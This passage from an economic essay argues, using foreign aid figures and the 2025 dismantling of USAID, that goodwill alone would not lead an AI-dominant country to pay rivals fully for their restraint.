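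On the same assumption, a government that valued a foreigner's wellbeing half as much as a citizen's would give money until foreigners had half its citizens' income. If the two countries started equally rich per person, the payer's citizens would be about five times as rich as the recipient's by the tenth year. The payer would then give nothing if it valued foreigners less than a fifth as much as citizens, and about 18 of the 50 it owed if it valued them half as much. To pay in full out of goodwill alone, it would have to value foreigners slightly more than its own citizens, because the payment would leave foreigners slightly richer.

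Foreign aid suggests that goodwill is much weaker than this. Rich donor countries gave about 0.33% of their national income in 2024, according to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The United States gave about 0.2%, and Norway, one of the most generous, about 1%. At the average rate, the payer in the example would pay about 2 in the tenth year instead of 50. Donors gave around 0.5% of their income in the early 1960s, and the share has fallen even though they became several times richer. Total aid did grow, as expected from the argument about diminishing returns, but payments for restraint have to keep up with the payer's economy.

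Aid is an imperfect test because donors often doubt that it works, and they usually get less in return than a payer would get from a rival's restraint. Optimists can also reply that a small share of an enormous economy would transform other countries. Forethought imagines the United States producing 99% of world output. Giving away 1% of its output would then double everyone else's income. People abroad could live very well on that, but their governments would have little power, and their countries might have been richer still if they had developed AI themselves.

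Goodwill can also disappear quickly. The United States was the world's largest aid donor for most of the years after the Second World War, but in 2025 the Trump administration dismantled its main aid agency, USAID, within about six months. Many health and food programmes ended while people still depended on them, even though American aid had cost only about a fifth of one percent of national income.
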